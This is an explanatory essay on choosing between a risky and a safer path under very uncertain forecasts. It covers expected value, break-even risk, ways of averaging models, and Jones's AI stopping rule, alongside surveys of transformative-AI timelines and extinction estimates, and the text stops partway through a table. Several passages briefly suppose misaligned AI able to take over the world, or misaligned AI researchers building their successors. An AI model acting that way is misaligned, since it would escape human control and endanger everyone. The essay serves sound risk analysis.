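# Choosing between a risky path and a safer, lower-value path when forecasts are very uncertain

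## What exactly is being compared?

Some decisions are between a course that may turn out very well or end in disaster and a safer one with less to gain. A patient with heart disease can have an operation that may cure or kill her, or she can go on living with the disease. Governments face similar choices in climate and energy policy, and physicists have faced them over experiments with a remote chance of very large harm. Much of the recent writing on the problem is about whether and how fast to build transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation as a whole, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Informed people disagree widely about how likely a disaster would be and when the decisive developments will come.

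The risky path is the option with the higher value if it succeeds and a substantial chance of catastrophe, meaning an outcome that destroys most or all of the value at stake. The safe path is worth less and carries less risk, but whether it is actually safe has to be checked in each case. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the common comparison. A roulette player can walk away unharmed, but a patient who refuses surgery still has heart disease. Similarly, a world that forgoes superintelligence still loses, by Bostrom's count, 170,000 people a day to disease, ageing and other causes.

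### Expected value, utility and credence

People usually compare options with uncertain results by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. She values staying dry but encumbered at 5, getting wet at 0, and walking dry and unencumbered at 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

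If the scores are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the advice reverses. The choice therefore depends on how much better success on the risky path would be than the safe path, and how much better the safe path would be than catastrophe, as well as on their order.

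Numbers that include this information about gaps are called utilities, and they need not be proportional to money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli described a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and argued that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it while a pauper could not. The ticket's average payout is 10,000 ducats for either man, but each further ducat is worth less to its owner than the one before, and the pauper would be staking ducats that matter a great deal to him. A person is risk-averse if she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payout. Decision theorists usually model this with a utility function that flattens as the amount grows.

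*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, points out that this model treats two different motives as one. Two coffee drinkers both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum before she gambles. Expected utility theory must give both the same flattening utility curve, and some philosophers count that against the theory.

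Ruin is a loss that leaves no further choices and no way to recover. Death during surgery is ruin for the patient, whereas a gambler who loses half his money can play again. Many catastrophes would be ruin, but a disaster that destroyed most of what people valued might still leave survivors able to rebuild. A plain expected-value calculation treats ruin like any other outcome, multiplying its very low value by its probability. People disagree about whether this gives ruin enough weight.

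Finally, the probability of disaster has to be a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1, because nobody can build transformative AI a thousand times and count the disasters. According to the economist Massimo Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, the idea goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who tied a person's probability for an event to her willingness to bet on it. Ramsey's test was to propose a bet and "see what are the lowest odds which he will accept". People can have a credence in any event, including one that can happen only once.

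### When it arrives and where it leads

Forecasts about a risky technology involve two kinds of uncertainty, and treating them as one causes much confusion. A timeline is a forecast of when a decisive development will arrive, while a risk forecast is about what will happen if people take the path that leads there. Someone can be uncertain about the timeline without being equally uncertain about the risk. One forecaster may have no idea whether transformative AI is three years away or thirty and still be confident that it will go well, while another may be fairly confident about the year but put the chance of disaster at one half.

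The heart patient, too, may not know how likely she is to die in surgery or how soon a more skilful surgeon will join the hospital. Bostrom's opening model leaves out timing and compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He then adds timing by letting the risk at launch fall each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die of ordinary causes.

Arrival dates affect the comparison indirectly. A later arrival means more years of background hazard, the yearly risk of death or catastrophe that continues while nobody takes the risky path. It also means more time to prepare, which may make the risky path less dangerous. Learning that arrival will be early could therefore also raise someone's estimate of that danger. This is a reason to state the forecasts of date and danger separately, since a single figure for "AI risk by 2050" doesn't show how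 much of the risk comes from the date.

### What "2% to 65%" means

Suppose someone reports that the chance of catastrophe is between 2% and 65%. Because a one-off catastrophe offers no sample to draw, this range has to be a statement of belief, which statisticians call a credible interval. Someone who gives a 90% credible interval is 90% sure, given what she knows, that the quantity lies inside it. Readers of opinion polls will mistake the range for a confidence interval, which shows how much the result could vary by chance because the pollster asked a thousand people rather than everybody. The percentage attached to a confidence interval is how often the method would capture the true value if the sampling were repeated many times.

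If a probability is already a degree of belief, it is unclear what quantity a range of probabilities describes, since being unsure of a probability sounds like being unsure how unsure one is. Marinacci opens his paper with a humorous example from *Star Trek*, in which Spock puts the probability that a man is on a certain planet at "81% ± .53". The decision analyst Ronald Howard, in *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988), takes the range to describe uncertainty about what he calls a definitive number, the number a person would adopt as her probability if she knew it. In his example of a type of nuclear reactor, this might be the failure rate that a complete understanding of the design would yield. On this view, a range of 2% to 65% means that several accounts of how the world works are still plausible, and that they would lead her to very different probabilities.

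Marinacci gives a medical example from earlier work with Itzhak Gilboa. John is 70, smokes, and has high cholesterol. He enters the same details into five online heart-risk calculators, which put his ten-year chance of a heart attack at 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%. The estimates differ because the calculators use different data and medical models, and John is unsure which to trust. If he trusts all five equally, his average is 36%. If he suspects that the two calculators showing 25% use the same model, and counts them once, the average rises to nearly 39%. Averages of this kind depend on judgements about which models to count separately, and those judgements are even harder for forecasts of AI risk because experts read one another's work.

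### Three models and a break-even point

In a simple example, the safe path yields 60 units of good for certain, while the risky path yields 100 units if it succeeds and 0 if catastrophe strikes. Three equally credible models give the chance of catastrophe as 2%, 20% and 65%. Treating the 60 units as certain is a simplification, as the heart patient's case shows, but it makes the structure of the choice easier to see.

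If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of the risky path is 100 × (1 − *p*). The two paths are equally good when this equals 60, so

break-even risk = 1 − 60/100 = 40%.

The risky path has a higher expected value than the safe path if the risk is below 40%, and a lower one if the risk is above that. The three risks average (2 + 20 + 65)/3 = 29%, which gives the risky path an expected value of 71.

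| Model | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of the risky path | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 98 | Risky |
| Middle | 20% | 80 | Risky |
| High | 65% | 35 | Safe |
| Average of the three | 29% | 71 | Risky |

The range of risks spans the break-even point, and a person who believed only the high model would be right to choose the safe path. Expected value still gives a definite answer, favoring the risky path by 71 to 60.

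The break-even risk depends only on the values, not on the forecasts. With a safe value *S*, a success value *V* and a catastrophe value *C*, it is (*V* − *S*)/(*V* − *C*), which reduces to 1 − *S*/*V* when catastrophe is worth zero. That choice of zero matters a good deal. If catastrophe is instead as bad as success is good, at −100, the break-even risk drops to 40/200 = 20%. The risky path at a 29% risk is then worth only 42, compared with 60 for the safe path, so the safe path is better even though the forecasts are the same.

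The same formula appears in other fields. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, by the mathematicians David Aldous and Thomas Bruss (2023), gives the example of a couple choosing a wedding venue months ahead. An outdoor venue is better if the day is dry, and an indoor one is better if it rains. The critical probability of rain, *p*, satisfies *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*a* − *c*)/(*d* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the values of the outdoor venue in dry and wet weather, and *c* and *d* are those of the indoor venue. With values of 100, 0, 60 and 60, the ratio is 40/60, so *p* is again 40%.

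Doctors have used a version of this comparison for decades. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic form by Pauker and Kassirer, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. That threshold varies widely with the stakes. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a clinician may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung.

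Bostrom's opening model applies the same arithmetic to AI. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it went well and kept death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching then raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, that is, if the risk *x* of universal death is below about 97%. If success would bring only 60 years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk at equal quality of life falls to about 33%. If 97% seems absurd, the first assumptions to check are the 1,400 years and his decision to count only people who exist now. Counting only existing people is a person-affecting view, whereas an impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist later.

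### Why the width drops out

The spread from 2% to 65% makes no difference to the answer because the expected value of the risky path is a straight-line function of the risk. Each extra percentage point of catastrophe risk lowers it by exactly one unit. Averaging the three expected values, (98 + 80 + 35)/3, therefore gives 71, the same as the expected value at the average risk of 29%, 100 × 0.71.

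Howard's general result is that a person who must decide once, with no further information coming, should use the mean of her distribution for the definitive number, rather than the median, which some had suggested. In the example, the median risk is 20%, and using it happens to lead to the same choice as using the mean. If the high model's estimate were 99% instead of 65%, the median would still be 20%, which would make the risky path look worth 80, but the mean would rise to just over 40%, making the safe path slightly better. The median doesn't reflect how high the worst model's estimate is, which is a serious fault for choices that involve catastrophe.

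*Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) argues that a person's probability for an event must equal the average of the candidate probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be correct, and that splitting her uncertainty into two levels has no conceptual advantage over treating it as one. Marinacci accepts the arithmetic but is uneasy about what it leaves out. He compares a person torn between two models, one that makes an event certain and one that makes it impossible, with a person whose models all give probabilities very close to one half. Both end up at 50%. Similarly, with equal weights, models that put the chance of catastrophe at 28%, 29% and 30% lead to the same choice as models that put it at 2%, 20% and 65%, or at 0%, 0% and 87%.

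The weights on the models can change the decision. If the high model gets a little under 54% of the credence and the low and middle models share the rest, the mean risk reaches 40% and the choice changes. Giving the high model 20% or 45% therefore leads to the same choice.

A definite answer can still be wrong. Aldous and Bruss show that a mistaken probability causes no loss if the guess and the truth fall on the same side of the break-even point. Otherwise, the loss grows with the distance of the truth from that point. If the high model is right, the person who took the risky path has given up 60 for a prospect worth 35, a loss of 25. If the low model is right, the person who stayed on the safe path has forgone 38. Aldous and Bruss also show that the average loss tends to grow with the square of the size of the error, so small errors do little harm on average. They explicitly exclude unlikely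 events with large consequences, so this result should not be applied to a tiny chance of an enormous disaster.

### How the width can come back

The result holds under four conditions, each of which can fail. The person makes a single choice, counts twice as much value as twice as good, is willing to average her models, and cannot learn anything before choosing.

If utility grows only with the square root of the units of good, a common way to model risk aversion, the safe path scores about 7.75 and success scores 10, so the break-even risk falls from 40% to about 22.5%. The mean risk of 29% is now too high, and the safe path wins. The width of the forecast still doesn't affect the choice, because a person certain that the risk was 29% would choose the same way. For the width to matter, the curve has to be applied to the expected values that the rival models give, rather than to the outcomes.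 Marinacci discusses criteria of this type, which suit someone who dislikes not knowing which model is right as well as disliking ordinary risk. Averaging the square roots of 98, 80 and 35 and squaring the result values the risky path at about 68 instead of 71. That still beats the safe path's 60, but a stronger dislike of not knowing which model is right would lower the figure further, in the extreme to 35, the risky path's value on the worst model.

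When a risk is repeated, the spread between the models also matters, and here it raises the chance of survival. Suppose a society must survive ten risky steps, the same model holds throughout, and the steps are independent given that model. At a known risk of 29% per step, its chance of getting through is about 3%. With the three models, it is about 31%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the low model is true. Howard states more generally that probabilities over several trials depend on more than the mean. They also depend on what has happened so far. Surviving one step should lower the estimated risk of the next from 29% to about 19%. A failure that doesn't end everything should raise the estimate of the remaining risks. In a group of similar reactors, each with the risks of the example, one accident should raise the probability of an accident at a second plant from 29% to about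 53%.

Averaging the three models may be the weak point. The example stipulated that each gets a third of the credence, but real models don't come with given weights. The encyclopedia entry on rivals to expected utility lists doubts about a single sharp probability among the four main challenges to the theory. Under deep uncertainty, where no set of weights can be defended against the others, the mean risk could be anywhere from 2% to 65%. The expected value of the risky path could then be anywhere from 98 to 35, so its comparison with 60 has no single answer. Decision theorists have proposed rules for such cases that don't require a single probability.

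The remaining condition is that nothing can be learned before the choice. If the models give probabilities of 28%, 29% and 30%, finding out which one is right would change nobody's mind, since all three favour the risky path. If they give 2%, 20% and 65%, finding out that 65% is right would lead a sensible person to take the safe path and spare her the loss of 25. So a wide range that straddles the break-even point can be a good reason to do research first, though it is irrelevant to someone who must choose today. As Howard notes, knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth at least as much as knowing its probability, but this is rarely possible. Research can also mean delay. The heart patient can ask for more tests, but she still has the disease while she waits for the results.

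## How wide is the uncertainty about dates and risk, and how should plans reflect it?

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive range from 2027 to the end of the century, and estimates of the chance that it leads to catastrophe range from about 3% to near certainty. Part of this spread is real disagreement about AI, and the rest arises because forecasters mean different things by "arrive" and "catastrophe". A planner needs to tell these two sources apart before using any of the numbers.

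### Forecasts of the date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, currently gives some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

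The group held later dates only months ago. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for a lesser milestone, an automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029. The latest change came mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model in August, the probability of that was less than 4%. The inference may be wrong, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If it is right, the model's range of forecasts was too narrow, even though the model was designed to express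 uncertainty.

Other forecasters expect the decisive development later, or give a date for a different development. The philosopher Toby Ord gives his own forecast in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay published by the research group Forethought, and describes the one Kokotajlo held earlier in the year. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), Jason Lee compares the AI Futures dates with those of an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports on the newest survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, showed dates for two relevant questions in its July list. Several of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

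| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 (80% interval: 2027 to after 2050) |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 (80% interval: 3 to 100 years away) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
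| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, in Lee | AI that outperforms top-tenth professionals across non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, in Portfolio | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Same survey | Machines that could automate every occupation | 2098 |

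The panel's date of 2050 applies only if such AI arrives before 2100. The median panellist thought this 80% likely, according to the institute's report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

Definitions explain much of the spread. In the AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 56 years, and the researchers cannot fully explain why. Lee complains that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can score the prediction a year later. In an October survey of 103 researchers described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 3.9% thought it could never exist.

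Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers planning their route from below can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud, but once they reach the mist they may disagree about whether they are in it yet. He set his threshold at the point where civilisation changes dramatically, because plans that mature after that are likely to be disrupted. Some readers objected that his examples of such change, including AI able to take over and a doubled rate of technological progress, could be years apart. Ord agreed, but replied that planners would still have to guess how a more precise milestone, such as the automation of remote jobs, related to the deadline that matters.

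Most published dates for advanced AI have moved earlier over the past decade. The AI Impacts surveys put the date for machines that outdo people at every task at 2061 in 2016 and 2047 in 2023. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he was saying two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Inc. Russia reported in November that his colleague Shane Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) cautions that outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures and that people who name the same year may have different things in mind.

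Recent progress gives some support to the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that the best-known forecasts are based on tidy test problems. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research than those forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Both could be right, because AI may have beaten most people's expectations on tests while its effect on actual research lagged behind. The date of transformative AI depends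 more on that effect than on test results.

### Estimates of catastrophe

AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely future AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. About one in ten invited researchers replied. According to Portfolio, the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers also predate nearly all the developments that changed the AI Futures group's views.

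Other published figures describe different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that MIT researchers consulted 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. These outcomes would be terrible, but many would leave most of the value at stake intact. IDM contrasts these figures with an earlier forecasting tournament's estimate of about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century.

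In September 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). The same month, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Hinton's 10% covers only the death of everyone within ten years, whereas the AI Impacts question had no deadline and included a permanent loss of power, so the matching figures are weak evidence of agreement. Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, gives no number but sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's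 human extinction warning*).

### Which average to use

The survey's mean is 18.3% and its median is 10%, so someone with a break-even risk of 15% would take the risky path if they used the median and reject it if they used the mean. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argues that "means are misleading" when a forecast multiplies several probabilities that are each very uncertain.

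Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each of six steps was, all of which have to happen for an out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe once somebody has built AGI. One step is that aligned AI, which pursues the goals people intend, turns out to be much harder to build than misaligned AI. The average answers for each step ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gives 18.7%. He then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six together. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or more.

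Low answers have this effect because later steps cannot make up for them. The product of several probabilities can never be higher than the lowest of them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% does not change the result. Bates takes the geometric mean of the synthetic forecasts, which multiplies the n forecasts together and takes the nth root, as the headline risk. It comes to 1.6%.

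For a single choice between two paths, however, the ordinary mean is the right one, as in the three-model example. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the risk is 0.01% or 50%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 25%, although the geometric mean of the two risks is only 0.7%. An insurer who priced the risk at 0.7% would lose heavily. The ordinary mean of Bates's synthetic forecasts was about 9.6%, six times his headline figure.

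Even 9.6% may be too low, because picking each step's answer separately assumes that the steps are unrelated. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. If one expert gives each of four steps a 20% chance and an equally credible expert gives each 90%, their overall estimates are 0.16% and about 66%, which average 33%. Picking each step's answer at random from either expert lowers the average to 9%. Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle" to such correlations. When he multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the mean rose to about 17%. He also had only one model of the steps. If several routes lead to catastrophe and people have to block all of them, multiplying the chances of blocking each one can push the risk estimate up.

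Some forecasters prefer geometric averages for combining several people's opinions about the same event into a single credence, since these averages have done well in tests against past questions. Someone who still thinks several quite different levels of risk are possible after doing this should take the ordinary mean of those levels before choosing.

Bates is more persuasive about planning than about the choice of a single number. Precautions designed for a 10% risk may suit neither a world where the risk is 1% nor one where it is 60%. His analogy is that the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but a shop that stocked trousers with 1.97 legs would sell none. He recommends preparing a strategy for each world and spending much more on finding out which one we are in. He suggests that it might be worth giving up much of AI's economic benefit in a high-risk world, while governments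 in a low-risk world might treat AI roughly as they now treat natural pandemics.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord applies similar reasoning to dates, arguing that most people should hold a broad distribution that covers both short and long timelines. His main reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Anyone confident of a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly, although among equals that happens half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence.

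His other reason is that many of the forecasters hold broad distributions. The distribution Ord describes for Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting very early dates, peaks in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 10% chance that arrival was more than 25 years away. Reporting only the median, "four years", would lead most listeners to expect arrival in three to five years. If the named year then passes without an arrival, people may also dismiss the warning.

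Someone who has studied the evidence closely could arguably trust her own reading over the crowd's. A critic of the essay who took roughly this view put 25% on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. That is much earlier than Ord's forecast, but it still leaves half the probability beyond five years. The AI Futures update is harder to reconcile with Ord's advice, because it now forecasts that one decisive milestone will probably arrive next year. Ord's argument allows for large changes when new evidence appears, but it suggests that someone reading the update should also give weight to Naam's data.

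Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to treat wide uncertainty as permission to pick any convenient date within the credible range. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear. Ord thinks this is unlikely to happen until the events are upon us, when only blunt, hurried responses will be possible. Deliberately postponing the technology is different from waiting for certainty and needs its own argument.

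Ord recommends a portfolio of projects suited to different arrival dates. Governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. But the professionals already working on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. Ord thinks they undervalue work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. By 2035 there could be different governments, different leading AI companies and much stronger public feeling about AI, so policies that look hopeless today might become possible.

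His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have real influence, counting the time to plan, write and publish it and for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If the book is worthless when transformative AI comes first and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of its full value. It therefore beats a quick project if its full value is more than 1.25 times the quick project's value.

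The result depends heavily on the forecast. With Kokotajlo's earlier median of 2030, a book begun in 2026 would keep a little under half its value, so it would have to be more than twice as good as the quick project to be the better choice. Ord accepts that other considerations also favour quick work, but notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time.

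### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

The same critic accepted that distributions should be broad but argued that most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because effort achieves more in that case. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, policies are easier to design for a world that resembles the present one, and the danger is probably greater if AI comes soon. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

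Suppose early arrival has a probability of 25%, and a given amount of effort achieves three times as much there. Returns diminish with the square root of effort, so four times the effort achieves twice as much. If a fraction *x* of all effort goes to early arrival, the expected result is

0.25 × 3 × √*x* + 0.75 × 1 × √(1 − *x*) = 0.75 × (√*x* + √(1 − *x*)).

The two terms have equal weight, so the best split is half and half. More generally, the best share for early arrival is *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²), where *a* is the probability of early arrival multiplied by the effectiveness of effort in that case, and *b* is the same product for late arrival.

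| Probability of early arrival | Effectiveness of early effort relative to late | Best share for early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Equal | 10% |
| 10% | 3 times | 10% |
| 25% | 3 times | 50% |
| 50% | 3 times | 90% |

With these returns, the best share of effort for early arrival changes quickly with its probability, so people who agree about almost everything else can recommend very different work. But moderate errors in the share lose little value. In the 25% case, where the best share is half, giving early arrival a quarter of the effort still achieves about 97% of the best result. Putting everything on either date achieves only 71%.

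The best split also depends heavily on how much of the work aimed at early arrival stays useful if arrival is late. If a quarter of it does, and no work aimed at late arrival helps with early arrival, the best share for early arrival rises from half to about three quarters. That share is probably too high, since students trained for a distant date may be useful sooner than expected.

These shares describe everyone's combined effort, so an individual should consider where other people are already working. If the ideal split is half and half but 80% of effort already goes to early arrival, the next hour of work is worth twice as much on late arrival. Ord and his critic may therefore disagree more about how effort is split now than about how it should be split. Another reader thought the field was neglecting early arrival in one respect, because it does a lot of research that could only pay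 off slowly and little to buy more time.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judges plans by a test that needs no exact numbers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, his response to the AI Futures update, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

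### When early also means more dangerous

The date affects how much time there is to act, and it may also affect the risk itself. Lifland and colleagues say that AI companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They add that China could probably steal the method for training such a system if a company builds one soon. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

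Late arrival has dangers too. Ord mentions that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan, the West's main source of advanced chips, and that people who warn about AI may have lost influence after years without a disaster. Early arrival is still plausibly more dangerous, but that view rests more on judgement than on measurement.

Its effect on plans can be large. In the three-model example, the 29% average risk of catastrophe could combine a 25% chance that AI arrives early, with a 56% risk, and a 75% chance that it arrives late, with a 20% risk. Early arrival would then account for nearly half of the average risk. If effort removes the same fraction of the risk in either case, it achieves 2.8 times as much under early arrival, close to the threefold advantage assumed above. But if the risk under early arrival is high because there is too little time to address it, effort may remove only half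 as large a fraction. The advantage then falls to 1.4, and the best share of effort for early arrival drops from about half to 18%.

For projects that pay off only if civilisation survives, such as retirement savings, the link between dates and risk is instead a reason to give more weight to late arrival. With the same figures, AI arrives late in about 85% of the futures without a catastrophe. A person could reasonably spend her working life preparing for early arrival and still save for old age.

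Because of this link, news about the date can change which path is better. The risk is 56% if AI arrives early, which is above the example's break-even point of 40%, and 20% if it arrives later, which is below it. Committing to the risky path now has an expected value of 71. Taking the safe path if AI is arriving early and the risky one otherwise has an expected value of 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 80 = 75. This plan works only if signs of early arrival appear while switching is still possible. Since Ord expects the date to stay uncertain until very late, governments and companies would have to agree beforehand on which signs count and how they will respond to them.

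## When does expected value favour the risky path?

Expected value favours the risky path whenever the chance of catastrophe is below the break-even risk. In the running example, the break-even risk was easy to find because success was worth 100 units of good and the safe path 60. In real choices, these values aren't given, so somebody has to judge how much better off people would be if they became far richer or lived far longer. Defensible judgements put the break-even risk anywhere from about 2% to over 90%.

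### Curvature and the break-even risk

If the 60 and the 100 are amounts of something like income, risk aversion lowers the break-even risk. Square-root utility lowered it from 40% to about 22.5%, but other curves are possible. If utility is the amount raised to some power *a*, the break-even risk is 1 − 0.6^*a*, and at a mean risk of 29% a person should take the risky path only if *a* is above about 0.67. Few people could say whether 0.6 or 0.7 describes them better, though the first favours the safer path and the second the risky one.

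These curves matter less when the payoff is enormous. Bostrom's opening model compares 40 years of life with 1,400, which gives a break-even risk of 97%. Taking the square root of each value lowers that only to 83%, because success is still nearly six times as good as the alternative. With a payoff that large, the curve would have to flatten much faster to justify caution.

People can easily apply risk aversion twice. Suppose someone valued the safe path at 60 because she would trade it for a gamble with at least a 60% chance of the best outcome and catastrophe otherwise. Her break-even risk is then 40%, which already reflects all her caution. Taking square roots afterwards would lower it to 22.5% for no reason. If the 60 and 100 are incomes instead, one square root may be right, but taking a second "to be careful" would lower the break-even risk to 12%.

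Analysts can make a similar mistake when they discount the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that a constant yearly risk of extinction works like a discount rate. For society as a whole, that rate is approximately the individual death rate plus the extinction risk minus the birth rate. An analyst who discounts future welfare for extinction risk and then subtracts the same risk as a separate chance of catastrophe has counted it twice.

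### Jones's stopping rule

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023 working paper, published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* of human extinction. After *T* years the society switches the AI off and, if people have survived, they keep their new level of consumption for good. Consumption is then e^(*gT*) times its old level, and the chance of having survived is e^(−*δT*). To keep the problem simple, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once.

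Consider one more year of use. It raises consumption by the fraction *g* in every later year. It also brings a chance *δ* of losing all those years. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The extra year of AI is worth having as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*. The gain and the loss apply to the same people over the same future, so the size of the population and the discount rate cancel out. The society should stop at the level of consumption *c** where

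*v*(*c**) = *g*/*δ*.

For the United States today, Jones puts *v* at about 6. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, which is $250,000 a year over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left. That is about six times consumption per person, which is about $40,000. As people get richer, *v* rises, because a further 10% of consumption does less for them and they have more to lose by dying. Growth therefore brings the stopping point closer.

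How quickly *v* rises depends on the utility curve, which economists often describe with a number *γ* that measures risk aversion. When *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. When *γ* is above 1, utility has a ceiling. For example, with *γ* = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, a year of life at consumption *c* has a utility of 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become.

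Jones supposes that the AI brings 10% growth a year, against the roughly 2% Americans are used to, and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio *g*/*δ* is then 10, so the society should keep using the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility, *v* is 6 + log *c*, so log *c* has to reach 4, and consumption has to grow 55-fold. With *γ* = 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, so consumption only has to reach 11/7 of its starting level.

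| Utility curve | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log (*γ* = 1) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
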